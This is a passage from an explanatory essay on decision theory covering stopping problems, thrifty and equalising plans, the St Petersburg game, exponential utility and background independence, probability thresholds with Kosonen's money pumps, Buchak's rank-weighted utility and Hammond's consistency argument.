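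Someone who uses the same gamble every time will eventually be knocked out. It is much better to use gamble 20 about a million times (2²⁰), then gamble 21 twice as many times, and so on. A gambler who does this has less than a 0.1% chance of ever being knocked out, and otherwise will almost surely reach the goal again and again. Starting with a higher number is safer still, but the higher the number, the closer the gamble is to doing nothing, and a gambler who does nothing never reaches the goal.

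The zero point can also create a reason to delay. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) studies problems such as guiding an aircraft to its destination without a collision. If the agent receives 1 for reaching the target, −1 for entering the unsafe region and 0 for every stage before that, it maximises its chance of success. Adding 1 to every stage changes these rewards to 2 for the target, 0 for the unsafe region and 1 for each earlier stage. The agent then does best to stay in the air for as long as possible, collecting 1 at each stage, instead of landing for a single 2. Moving the zero point made no difference in the three-round example because all histories had the same number of stages. Here the agent can influence the number of stages, and the rewards for delay all lie in the future, so ignoring the past doesn't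 remove the reason to delay.

### Thrifty and equalising plans

Dubins and Savage found that an optimal plan must be both thrifty and equalising. A plan is thrifty if it never gives up any of the value the agent could still achieve, and equalising if it doesn't leave valuable opportunities open for ever. The lecture notes *Thrifty and equalizing policies* (2023) define both terms exactly for problems in which no stage has a negative value.

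Let V\* be the highest value that any plan can reach or come arbitrarily close to. In the stopping problem this is 1, at every stage. As the agent carries out a plan π, we can keep a running sum:

M = value collected so far + V\* from the current position

At the start, nothing has been collected, so M equals V\*. Its average can't rise after that, because V\* already takes account of everything the agent could do and how chance might respond. It falls whenever the agent makes a choice that gives up part of what it could have achieved. If Λ is the level that the average of M approaches in the long run and V(π) is the expected value of the plan, then

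V\* ≥ Λ ≥ V(π)

and the plan's total shortfall has two parts:

V\* − V(π) = (V\* − Λ) + (Λ − V(π))

The first part is value lost through mistakes, and a plan is thrifty if this is zero. The second is value the agent keeps within reach but never collects, and a plan is equalising if this is zero. Since neither part can be negative, a plan is optimal if and only if both are zero.

| Plan in the stopping problem | Value | Lost through mistakes | Never collected |
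|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at stage 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Stop at stage 99 | 99/100 | 1/100 | 0 |
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The plan to wait for ever is thrifty but not equalising. Waiting never reduces the value the agent can still achieve, because it can always get as close to 1 as it likes by stopping later. Every plan that stops is equalising but not thrifty, because stopping at stage n leaves the agent 1/(n + 1) short of 1.

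An agent that checks each step by asking how much it can still achieve is testing only whether its plan is thrifty. The lecture notes prove that a plan is thrifty exactly when, with probability 1, every action it prescribes preserves V\*. This test is enough if the game has a last round, because nothing remains to be collected afterwards, so every plan is equalising. It is also enough if the agent discounts the future at a constant rate and there is a limit to what any position can be worth, since the discounted value of whatever remains shrinks to zero. *How to Gamble If You Must* covers more than such cases, but the equalising condition also holds automatically in some later applications. For example, in a class of games in *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008), every strategy is equalising, so any thrifty strategy is optimal.

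Chatterjee and colleagues prove the two-part result for reaching a target before disaster, where V\* is the highest achievable probability of success. A pilot who can circle safely for ever and land at any time makes no mistake by circling once more, but a plan to circle for ever has no chance of success. Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, write that the result holds "in great generality".

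The agent in the stopping problem has no optimal plan, but it can have a nearly optimal one. Dubins and Savage didn't address nearly optimal plans. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, later gave exact conditions for a plan to come within a chosen margin of the best achievable value. In the simplest case, shown in the table, the two losses together must not exceed that margin, so an agent willing to miss the best value by 0.01 can stop at stage 99.

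### Pollock on optimal plans

If some problems have no optimal plan, then a theory of rationality can't require agents to find one in every problem. Pollock reaches this conclusion by a different argument. In classical decision theory, an agent should choose actions one at a time by their expected value. Researchers in automated planning usually choose whole plans by expected value and assume that classical theory justifies this. Pollock points out that choosing whole plans can conflict with choosing actions one at a time, because the best plan may include an action that wouldn't be chosen on its own.

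He thinks that agents often have to choose actions in groups, and that a single action is rational because a rationally chosen plan prescribes it. But he doesn't require the plan to be optimal, because adding an unrelated errand can always reverse the ranking of two plans. He calls improving one master plan piece by piece "locally global planning".

This helps with the stopping problem up to a point. At stage 99, waiting one more stage would raise the prize from 0.9900 to about 0.9901, so stopping isn't the best action considered alone, but someone who accepts Pollock's view can still defend it as part of a reasonable plan. However, an agent that accepts every improvement it finds will change "stop at stage 99" to "stop at stage 100", then to "stop at stage 101", and end up waiting for ever, like the agent that reconsiders one action at a time. To avoid this, it has to stop improving its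 plan at some point. If thinking reduces its payoff by even 0.001 per stage, it has reason to stop by about stage 31, when another stage would add less than that to the prize.

### The St Petersburg game

In the stopping problem, each plan has a finite value but there is no best one. The St Petersburg game raises a different difficulty, because a single gamble has an infinite expected value. The house tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player receives 2ⁿ units. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible result adds 1 to the expected value:

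½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no limit, although half of all players receive only 2 units and just one in 512 receives 1,024 or more.

Suppose an agent values every unit equally and holds a ticket for one game. Once the house has tossed the coin, the agent has some finite prize. A ticket for a new game has a higher expected value than any finite prize, so the agent would rather have the new ticket. It would even pay a fee of 1 unit for the exchange, whether it has won 2 units or a billion.

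The agent can foresee this before the first toss. If it intends to make the exchange, it effectively holds the second ticket minus 1 unit. That is worse than the first ticket, since it offers the same chances of the same prizes with 1 unit taken off each. Expected value alone can't show this, because both prospects have infinite expected value. We also need the principle that a prospect is better if it gives more at every level of luck. By that principle, the agent should plan to keep its first prize, yet it will want to change this plan whatever the result.

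The consistency proof doesn't apply here, because it assumes finite expected values. Evaluating from the decision time onward doesn't help, because that is what leads the agent to give up its prize. If the agent can make the exchange as often as it likes, it will never keep any prize and will go on paying fees.

The problem disappears if the house has limited funds. If it can pay at most 2²⁰ (about a million) units, a ticket is worth 21 units on average. An agent that can exchange its prize once for a new ticket, free of charge, should do so if it has won 2, 4, 8 or 16 units, and keep any larger prize. It can plan this in advance and will still agree with the plan afterwards. The option to exchange now raises the average from 21 to about 37 units.

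Some defenders of unlimited expected value accept the inconsistency in the infinite game but attribute it to the mathematics. They argue that when the average is higher than every possible result, it is no surprise that the player will be disappointed by whatever happens. Because the case itself is strange, they don't think a strange answer counts against the theory.

Critics reply that this makes an exception to a principle the defenders need elsewhere. It seems irrational to choose something while knowing that you will want to give it up whatever you learn, and this is a common reason for accepting the independence axiom. The reason seems just as good when there are infinitely many possible results as when there are two. But applying the principle to infinite cases rules out unlimited utility, so someone who restricts it to finite cases needs to explain why. They can point out that many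 things true of finite sums fail for infinite ones, but this only shows that the restriction is possible and doesn't justify it.

Another reply treats the agent after the toss as a different person with different preferences. The earlier self can then try to bind the later one, or resolve to keep the prize, which avoids the fee. But a resolute agent that wins 2 units has to turn down a ticket it considers infinitely more valuable, to follow a plan it made before it knew the result.

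Defenders can also admit that their view has this fault and argue that its rivals have worse ones. They may add that nobody will ever face the exchange, because no house has unlimited funds. But an agent can be affected without finding such a house. If it gives even a tiny probability to a stranger's claim that he can pay any prize, the stranger's game has infinite expected value for it. An upper limit on utility would keep the expected value finite, but it would also lead to the timid choices that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

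## Should value already realised affect the next choice?

Under expected total value, value already realised does not affect the comparison between options. But if utility has an upper limit and levels off as the total grows, the worth of a further gain usually depends on how much value the agent already has.

Suppose an agent's utility from a total value of x is

u(x) = x / (x + 10)

which rises from 0 towards 1 without ever reaching it. The agent can have a sure gain of 10 or a 50% chance of gaining 40.

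| Past total | Utility of the sure 10 | Expected utility of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | Sure 10 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.667 | Equal |
| 100 | 0.917 | 0.921 | Gamble |

For an agent that starts from nothing, the first 10 units cover half the distance to the limit, and the next 30 add only 0.3. Between 100 and 140 the curve is almost straight, so an agent in that range chooses almost entirely by average gain, which is 20 for the gamble.

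This makes good sense if x is money the agent still holds, because a richer person can better afford to lose. If x is past enjoyment, it's harder to see why someone with a happy childhood should take bigger risks with their old age.

### An agent that forgets its gains

An agent that keeps counting its past total has no consistency problem, because it maximises the expected utility of whole histories. Suppose it knows that it will first receive 100 and then face the choice above. It plans to gamble, and after receiving the 100 it still wants to.

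An agent that resets its total to zero at each decision makes the same plan, because the 100 is still to come when it plans. Once the 100 has arrived, the agent counts only what is still to come. The sure 10 now has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble 0.4, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the sure 10, even though it has learned nothing new since making the plan.

Someone could profit from this. Suppose the agent is due to get the sure 10 and can swap between it and the gamble for a fee of 1 unit each time. Before receiving the 100, it pays to switch to the gamble. After receiving the 100, it pays to switch back, because it now prefers even a sure 9 to the gamble. It ends with 108 units for certain, when it could have had 110 by keeping the sure 10. An agent that foresaw its own reset would refuse the first swap.

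Resetting can also do harm when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. The forum post *Are your values about the world* describes an agent that scores each action by the square root of the number of lives it saves. The agent prefers a 90% chance of saving one life (0.90) to a 50% chance of saving three (0.87), so it takes the first option each time if it faces the choice ten times. If it scored all ten choices together, it would prefer to take the second option every time, because that has an expected utility of 3.82, compared with 3.00 for the first.

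### Which utility functions ignore a known past

Some agents can reset their total without any of these problems. To find out which, suppose that adding a past total c never changes how an agent ranks gambles. Then u(c + x), as a function of x, ranks all gambles exactly as u(x) does. Two utility functions that do this can differ only in their zero and their unit, so

u(c + x) = a(c) × u(x) + b(c), where a(c) is positive

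Taking the slope of both sides removes b(c):

u′(c + x) = a(c) × u′(x)

Moving up by c therefore multiplies the slope by the same factor wherever we start. The weights of exponential discounting had the same property, and here too only an exponential has it. The slope must be proportional to e^(−βx) for some fixed β. If β is zero, the slope is constant and utility is linear. Otherwise, choosing a convenient zero and unit, we get

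u(x) = (1 − e^(−βx)) / β

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula, with positive β for risk-averse agents and negative β for risk-seeking ones. It also gives the certainty equivalent of a gamble X, which is the sure amount the agent ranks equal to it:

CE(X) = −(1/β) × ln E[e^(−βX)]

Adding c to every outcome of X adds c to this amount. With β = 0.1, for example, the 50% chance of 40 is worth a sure 6.75, so the agent prefers the sure 10 whether its past total is 0 or 100.

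The derivation assumes that utility has a slope everywhere, but *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) notes that the result holds for any increasing utility function. Economists call the property constant absolute risk aversion. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) derives it for agents with expected-utility preferences whose valuations of separate risky choices are additive.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same two functions from the theory of planning. They ask which scores of total reward a planner can optimise by working backwards from the end, without tracking the reward collected so far. Such a score must rank plans the same way whatever fixed reward has already been collected. It must also satisfy a form of the independence axiom, so that improving what happens after one chance outcome never makes the whole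 plan worse. The median meets only the first condition. Marthe and colleagues prove that, among scores that vary continuously with the prospect, only the mean and the exponential certainty equivalents meet both.

A planner can still work backwards with a function like x/(x + 10) if it treats the running total as part of its position. It then has to find the best choice for every total it might have reached, which Marthe and colleagues say takes much more computation.

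Giving up expected utility doesn't add many options. *Additive consistency of risk measures* (2013) examines rules that also reweight probabilities according to how good each outcome is compared with the others. It proves that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the certainty equivalent only if the utility function is linear or exponential.

### What discounting changes

If an agent with exponential utility discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward at stage t by γᵗ, value already realised still doesn't affect its next choice. But the value still to come at stage t is also multiplied by γᵗ in the total, so the agent treats risks at that stage as if β were βγᵗ. It therefore tolerates more risk in later rewards. Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the best plan may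 then call for different actions in the same situation at different times.

Suppose β = 0.1, γ = 0.9, and the agent will be offered a choice at some later stage between a sure 10 and a 50% chance of 40. Judged in advance, the gamble is worth a sure 9.50 at stage 4 and a sure 10.21 at stage 5. So the agent plans to take the sure 10 if the offer comes by stage 4, and to gamble if it comes later. If it restarts its discounting at every stage, its risk parameter will be back at 0.1 at stage 5, and it will take the sure 10 instead of gambling as planned. An exponential discounter with linear utility could restart without changing any plans. With exponential utility, the agent needs to know the current stage to follow its plan, but not its past gains.

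In 1975 Evan Porteus proposed a different criterion that keeps the risk parameter fixed. It values a position at the immediate reward plus γ times the certainty equivalent of the next position's value. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) builds learning algorithms on this criterion, partly because optimising the utility of the discounted total can lead to inconsistent behaviour. The best plan under Porteus's criterion can make the same choice in a given position at every stage, but it no longer maximises the expected utility of the discounted total. Naskar and colleagues report that the two criteria can rank plans differently.

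### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

For a moral agent, the total might include everything good or bad that has ever happened. Philosophers first objected to this kind of dependence on the past when criticising the view that a population is better when its average wellbeing is higher. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems absurd.

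Wilkinson uses this "Egyptology Objection" against people who reject fanaticism (recklessness about tiny chances of large prizes). Both of his versions assume that the value of an outcome is the sum of all value across space and time, and that the agent's choice has no effect on ancient Egypt.

In the first version, the agent knows how much value ancient Egypt contained. Wilkinson's principle of Background Independence requires that adding the same known value to every outcome of two prospects never changes their ranking. If an agent violates it, the correct option in some choices depends on how much value Egypt contained. The function x/(x + 10) violates it. If the rest of the past adds up to 0, the agent should take the sure 10 when Egypt contributed 0 and gamble when it contributed 100.

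The second version is for people who accept Background Independence but reject fanaticism. For them, some sure value v is at least as good as some small probability ε of any prize. Wilkinson makes the agent uncertain about Egypt. He assumes this uncertainty is independent of the gamble and follows a very wide Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that it has no average.

The sure v helps the agent reach a given level of total value only if the total would otherwise have fallen short by v or less. The long shot, if its prize is large enough, helps in a fraction ε of all the cases that would have fallen short. If the curve is wide enough, the long shot helps in more cases than the sure v, whatever the level. The long shot is then more likely to reach every level, so it is better by stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is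 at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. If v is one life and ε is one in a million, the curve is wide enough when its scale (half its width at half its height) is a million lives.

*Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) proves a related result for gambles that are favourable on average. Accepting such gambles is stochastically dominant when the background risk is sufficiently spread out, and this background risk can have an upper limit.

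Wilkinson thinks the second version is less damaging than the first, because an agent may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out such a wide distribution. He still finds it absurd that beliefs about Egypt should matter at all.

Beckstead and Thomas use distant galaxies to argue against timidity, the view that a slight drop in probability sometimes outweighs any finite increase in the payoff. In their example, which concerns the creation of good lives, the probability p is a trillion times q, and the number of lives N is more than a trillion times n.

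| | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create nobody | n lives | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | n lives | n lives | 0 |
| Option C | n + N lives | 0 | 0 |

The agent can't affect the n lives in the first column, which are in another galaxy. So option B creates n lives with probability q, while option C creates over a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. Yet a timid theory implies that in some case of this kind, C is no better than B. Beckstead and Thomas allow that our evaluations might depend modestly on things we can't affect, but they object to how extreme the dependence is here.

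Their argument assumes that lives keep their full value even when far away, but it doesn't require Wilkinson's heavy-tailed distribution. The remote lives exist in exactly the cases in which option C succeeds, so they aren't part of a fixed background. This could happen without any contact between the galaxies, for example if the remote lives and option C's success both depended on the same unknown law of physics.

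### Exponential utility as a test case

Exponential utility with positive β separates these arguments. With β = 0.1, utility never exceeds 10. A sure gain of 10 has a utility of 6.3, while a 10% chance of any prize has an expected utility below 1, so the agent is not a fanatic. Yet the agent's choices don't depend on a known past, so the first version of Wilkinson's objection doesn't apply. Wilkinson cites concave or bounded utility functions as proposals that violate Background Independence, which is true of most such functions but not of exponential utility.

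In the second version, the background B is uncertain but independent of the agent's gamble X, so

E[e^(−β(X + B))] = E[e^(−βX)] × E[e^(−βB)]

If the last factor is finite, it is the same for every option and the agent can ignore B. The long shot then can't be stochastically dominant, because dominance would give it the higher expected utility. If the last factor is infinite, as it is for a Cauchy distribution, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity and the agent's rule no longer ranks them. The agent could use stochastic dominance to choose between them, and would then accept the long shot, as Wilkinson predicts.

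The argument therefore works only if the past may have been worse than any given limit, with probabilities that shrink slowly as the possibilities get worse. A finite number of people lived in ancient Egypt, so it's doubtful that anyone should be this uncertain about it. Uncertainty about the whole universe could be much wider.

Beckstead and Thomas's argument still applies to exponential utility. With β = 0.1 and n = 277, option C is no better than option B, however large N is. If the 277 remote lives were certain to exist, they would not affect the comparison, and C would be about a trillion times better. An agent that ignores a fixed past can still care about remote events that are correlated with its own success.

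This utility function also has no lower limit, so the agent is extremely sensitive to rare disasters. With β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 units is as bad as losing 862 for certain. Thoppe and colleagues give an example that uses Porteus's criterion with the same risk parameter and a discount factor of 0.9. An agent can stay where it is and receive nothing, or collect 1 unit with a 1% risk of falling into a state where it loses 10 units per step forever. With linear utility, collecting is slightly better. With exponential utility, collecting has a value of −47.6.

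If totals can be arbitrarily good or bad, every increasing utility function that ignores a known past is unlimited in at least one direction. Beckstead and Thomas use "negative recklessness" to mean accepting any sure harm to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently large harm. They find this about as counterintuitive as recklessness about gains. But they are especially sceptical of a lower limit on value, because further years of suffering don't seem to matter less and less. Someone who agrees could accept exponential utility's treatment of disasters more easily than its treatment of gains.

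### Caring about the difference one makes

An agent could also exclude ancient Egypt from its calculations by valuing only the difference it makes. It would compare the outcome of acting with the outcome of doing nothing, and apply its attitude to risk to the difference. Whatever it can't affect then cancels out, including lives in other galaxies that are correlated with its success.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that the desire to make a difference can conflict with benevolence, meaning the desire for the world to be better. In one example, Jon hears of a landslide and can join the rescue. If the disaster is mild, he will save two people and one will die. If it is severe, he will save six and fourteen will die. If Jon always prefers to make a bigger difference, he should hope that the disaster is severe. The paper compares this to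 hoping for a disease that takes 20 years off your life, where therapy can restore six, rather than one that takes three years, where therapy can restore two.

Greaves and colleagues concede that Jon's hope is harmless in one respect, because he can't choose how severe the disaster is. If he could, the harm would count as part of the difference he makes. An agent that simply maximises the expected difference makes the same choices as one that maximises expected total value, since the two quantities differ only by the value of what would have happened anyway.

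Risk aversion about the difference the agent makes is more serious, because it can lead the agent to choose a worse prospect. Suppose that if the agent does nothing, a coin toss decides whether 20 people survive or none. A safe option saves ten more people either way, leaving 30 or 10 survivors. A risky option leaves 31 survivors where there would have been none, and 11 where there would have been 20. The risky option is better for the people involved than the safe one, because it offers the same chances with one extra survivor in each case. But the difference the agent makes would be +31 or −9, compared with a certain +10. If the agent applies exponential utility with β = 0.1 to these differences, it ranks the risky option below even doing nothing.

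Greaves and colleagues conclude that this kind of risk aversion violates stochastic dominance. They also argue that it can lead a group to defeat its own purpose. Suppose 100 donors each choose between a 90% chance of saving one life and a 50% chance of saving three, with independent results. If each is cautious about their own contribution and takes the first option, they will save 90 people on average and can't save more than 100. If they all took the second, they would save 150 on average, with more than a 99.9% chance of saving over 100.

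A defender can say that people may reasonably care about their own achievements as well as the state of the world. Greaves and colleagues leave this open and claim only that such preferences don't express benevolence. The agent also needs a clear idea of what "doing nothing" would be. Greaves and colleagues mention comparing the options directly with each other instead, but warn that with risk aversion this produces cycles.

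The agent that reset its total to zero was in a similar position. It measured each gain against what it had at the time, so its baseline moved with each gain.

### How many stages, and where is zero?

So far we have assumed that adding up the values of stages gives the right total. Schwarz's main objection to this, in *Aggregating utility across time*, concerns choices that affect how many stages there will be. In his example, eleven stages worth 1 each total more than a single stage worth 10, but they total less if we subtract 2 from every stage. Any subtraction greater than 0.1 reverses the order, because subtracting k from every stage takes 11k from the long history and only k from the short one. At k = 0.1, both total 9.9.

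Whether a long shot is worth taking can therefore depend on where the zero point is set. Suppose an agent can choose either one stage worth 10 or a 10% chance of 110 stages worth 1 each, with no stages otherwise. The long shot has the higher expected total, 11 compared with 10. But if we subtract 2 from the value of every stage, the long shot's expected total becomes −11, while the single stage is worth 8.

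In expected utility theory, the choice of zero is usually arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale. Someone who adds up stages can reply that their zero marks a stage that makes a history neither better nor worse, so subtracting 2 from every stage's value would misdescribe the stages. This answers the complaint about scaling but not Schwarz's other complaint, that enough barely tolerable stages will always outweigh a short and happy life. For example, 1,001 stages worth 0.01 each still beat one stage worth 10. A curved utility function doesn't help, because any increasing function of the total ranks these two histories the same way.

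Averaging over stages prevents this, but it ranks a long life at −10 per stage above a single stage at −11. Schwarz finds both methods unacceptable as general requirements of rationality. He proposes that the agent rank whole sequences directly, using its preferences at the time of the choice. Someone who thinks long and short lives differ only in how much good they contain can reject his verdict about the short and happy life, but Schwarz thinks preferring that life is at least permissible.

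If an agent ranks whole sequences, earlier stages can affect the value of later ones in any way the agent cares about, so the past can matter even to an agent that is neutral about risk. For example, a chess player may value a surprising move more after a dull opening. Schwarz also asks why anyone who stops adding value across the stages of a life should still add it across people. Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt relies on adding across people, so those who reject such adding can allow the past to matter, though they still have to explain why ancient Egypt should matter.

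## Can a rule that plays down long shots stay consistent over time?

An agent can value each additional unit equally and still turn down most long shots if it gives small probabilities less weight than they have in an expected value calculation. In the simplest version, it ignores every probability below 1%.

Suppose the agent wins a prize of 1,000 units only if five successive attempts all succeed, each with a 30% chance. The probability of winning is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so at the start the agent treats the prize as worthless. After one success the probability is 0.81%, which the agent still ignores. After two it is 2.7%, and the agent now values its chance of winning at 27 units.

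This can lead an agent to abandon its plan. Suppose someone will offer the agent 20 units for its place after two successes. In advance, a plan to sell gives a 9% chance of 20 units and is worth 1.8. A plan to play on gives only the 0.24% chance of the prize, which the agent values at nothing, so it plans to sell. But after two successes, it values playing on at 27 units and refuses the 20. An agent that maximises expected value would plan to play on, since that is worth 2.43 in advance and selling is worth 1.8, and it would still want to play on after two successes.

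The proof that maximizing expected value is consistent over time fails for a rule with a probability threshold. One continuation may be better than another only because of a prize that, judged in advance, is too improbable to count.

### Money pumps against a threshold

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to a sure loss when it acts on its own preferences. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, uses several against agents that ignore small probabilities.

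Her main one can be adapted to the five chances. Before the first chance, a stranger offers the agent a contract that costs 1 unit and obliges it to sell its place after two successes. The agent foresees that without the contract it will play on, and at this point it values playing on at zero. The contract gives it a 9% chance of a net gain of 19 units and a 91% chance of losing 1 unit, an average gain of 0.8 units, so it signs. But it could have sold its place after two successes without a contract, so signing leaves it 1 unit poorer than it needed to be, however the chances turn out.

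A defender can reply that the agent never had the option of selling for free, given what it would have chosen later. Kosonen answers that the argument is a criticism of the agent's preferences, and that with other preferences the agent would have had this option. Her answer seems right, because only the agent's own later choice prevents it from selling for free.

The agent might avoid paying for the contract by judging each offer as it comes, without considering its later choices. But Kosonen shows that such an agent, with a threshold just below 1%, would risk one cent for a 1% chance of $10. If it won, it would risk $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, and if it won again, it would risk $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million. Each gamble looks good on its own, but by accepting all three the agent ends up pursuing a one-in-a-million chance, which its threshold was supposed to rule out.

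The agent could instead be resolute and keep to its original plan. In the game with five chances, this only means accepting 20 units when it would rather play on. Kosonen objects to resoluteness using a case with losses. Suppose the agent has a 98% chance of receiving 1 unit. Otherwise it must choose between nothing and a gamble that loses a million units with probability 49% and gains 1 unit with probability 51%. In advance, the plan to gamble has a 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.98% chance of losing the million, which the agent ignores. It expects 1 unit from gambling and only 0.98 from choosing nothing, so it plans to gamble. If it is resolute and reaches the choice, it will accept a 49% chance of losing a million units for a 51% chance of gaining 1. Kosonen adds that an agent that isn't resolute would still commit to this choice beforehand if it could.

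A lower threshold doesn't remove the problem. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000. An agent that follows this rule makes the same plan if it has one chance in 5,000 of facing the choice. It is less likely to face the choice, but the choice is just as bad if it does.

The agent could also adopt a narrower policy of refusing to pay for any plan that it could get for less. This rules out the contract. But if the contract offered an 8.99% chance of the 20 units instead of 9%, it would no longer be the same plan at a higher price, and the agent would sign. Kosonen also finds the policy hard to justify, because it forbids the contract but lets the agent end up playing on, which the agent considers even worse in advance.

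Thresholds cause trouble even in a single choice. If an agent ignores probabilities below 1%, a 0.99% chance of 10,000 units is worth nothing to it and a 1% chance is worth 100. It would give up almost 100 units for an increase in probability that adds 1 unit on average. Kosonen finds this less worrying than the contract, because the agent at least gets something in return. Shrinking probabilities gradually as they approach the threshold would reduce the sacrifice, though a larger prize could increase it again.

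It is also unclear which probabilities an agent should compare with the threshold. In a lottery with 200 different prizes, each with a probability of 0.5%, ignoring every improbable outcome leaves nothing to average. Someone who takes a 0.5% risk of death every day can ignore it each time, but has an 84% chance of dying within a year. Defenders reply to the second kind of objection that an agent should evaluate similar choices together. Kosonen points out that this doesn't help against her money pumps. All five versions of the view she examines violate the independence axiom, including ones that ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes.

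### The common-ratio tree

Many people violate independence without ignoring anything. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The sums were hypothetical, but 3,000 was roughly a family's monthly income. In this first choice, 80% took the sure sum. When they chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000. So at least 45% must have taken the sure sum in the first choice and the chance of 4,000 in the second.

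Expected utility can't explain this combination. If nothing has a utility of 0, people who take the sure sum have

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000)

so they should also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. Economists call the pattern the common-ratio effect, because both choices have the same ratio of probabilities, 1 to 0.8 and 0.25 to 0.2.

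The two choices fit into one decision tree. An agent has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and otherwise gets nothing. Planning to take the sure sum gives it a 25% chance of 3,000 overall, while planning to gamble gives it a 20% chance of 4,000. An agent that has the majority's preferences and judges plans in advance by these overall odds plans to gamble, but takes the 3,000 if it reaches the choice.

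Kahneman and Tversky also presented this tree to 141 people, who had to decide before the first stage. This time 78% chose the sure 3,000, treating the first stage as irrelevant because it was the same for both options. So most people planned to take the option that most people choose once the first stage is over, even though most choose the other option when they see only the overall odds.

### Weighting by rank

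In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that allows the common-ratio pattern. The agent starts with the worst possible outcome and considers each improvement on it in turn. It weights an improvement by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that expresses its attitude to risk. For a prize x with probability p and otherwise nothing, this gives

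value = r(p) × u(x)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p, the agent cares more about how badly things might go. The function r(p) = (p + p²)/2 produces the reversal when utility equals money.

| When the agent scores the options | Sure 3,000 | 80% chance of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| On reaching the choice | 3,000 | 2,880 |
| In advance | 469 | 480 |

When the agent reaches the choice, it gives the 80% chance a weight of only 72%. In advance, both plans are risky, and the agent gives the 25% chance a weight of 15.6% and the 20% chance a weight of 12%, reducing both by almost the same proportion.

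Some functions produce no reversal in this tree. With r(p) = p², the agent chooses the sure 3,000 at both times, because (0.2/0.25)² equals 0.8². But the same agent reverses its choice in other trees. Suppose a coin toss gives it either 10 units or a choice between a sure 3 units and an even chance of 10. Before the toss, it plans to gamble, because it values that plan at 5.63 and the plan to take the 3 units at 4.75. If it then has to choose, it takes the 3 units, because it now values the gamble at only 2.5.

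Buchak's theory makes long shots less attractive without ruling them out. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of only one in a trillion, but a large enough prize can still make up for that unless utility has an upper limit. With r(p) = (p + p²)/2, tiny probabilities get about half their usual weight, so doubling the prize's utility is enough to compensate. An agent with either function is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense if its utility has no upper limit.

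### Hammond's argument from trees

In 1988 Peter Hammond argued that consistent choice in decision trees requires expected utility. The forum post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* explains the premises of his paper, which has the same title. One is consequentialism, in a narrower sense than the ethical doctrine. It requires acceptable behaviour to lead to the same consequences in two trees whenever the same consequences are achievable in both. The other is consistency, which requires the agent to behave at a choice point as it would if the tree began there.

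Suppose an agent prefers the sure 3,000 in a direct choice. By consistency, it must also take the 3,000 in the common-ratio tree, where it has a 25% chance of reaching the same choice. This gives it a 25% chance of 3,000 overall. A second tree offers this prospect and a 20% chance of 4,000 in a single choice at the start. The agent can achieve the same two prospects in both trees, so consequentialism requires it to choose the 25% chance of 3,000 in the second tree too. Together, the premises rule out the majority's answers.

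The same reasoning works for any two prospects, any probability above zero, and any third prospect in place of "nothing", which gives the independence axiom. Hammond applies his premises to every finite tree and shows that they also produce a complete and transitive ranking. If small changes in probability also never cause jumps in preference, the agent must rank prospects by expected utility. This rules out weighting probabilities as Buchak does, unless r(p) = p.

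An agent with the majority's preferences can accept the premises by describing the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a sure 3,000 may be worse than just getting nothing. If the disappointment is as bad as losing 1,500, the gamble is worth 3,200 − 300 = 2,900 at the choice point, so the agent takes the 3,000. It also plans to take the 3,000 in the tree, where that plan is worth 750 and the gamble 725. In a direct choice between the two overall odds, it has no sure sum to turn down, so it prefers the 20% chance, by 800 to 750. Ordinary expected utility then reproduces all three of Kahneman and Tversky's majority choices.

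The forum post notes that Hammond's framework needs such descriptions, because anything that ought to affect the decision, including regret, has to count as a consequence. In *Time, Hope, and Independence*, Faria (2016) objects that some motives concern a whole prospect rather than any one outcome. Certainty is an example, since an outcome is certain only because no other is possible. Faria concedes that no argument can completely rule out the finer descriptions. But if an agent may describe outcomes however it likes, expected utility can accommodate almost any behaviour, and Hammond's conclusion rules out very little.

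Even the first premise can be read in more than one way. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* distinguishes a version based on utilities from one based on preferences, and gives a counterexample in which an agent satisfies the preference-based version but not the utility-based one.

Faria shows that independence follows from three conditions on choice over time:

- dynamic consistency;
- separability, which here means that the agent evaluates the rest of a tree as if it were the whole tree;
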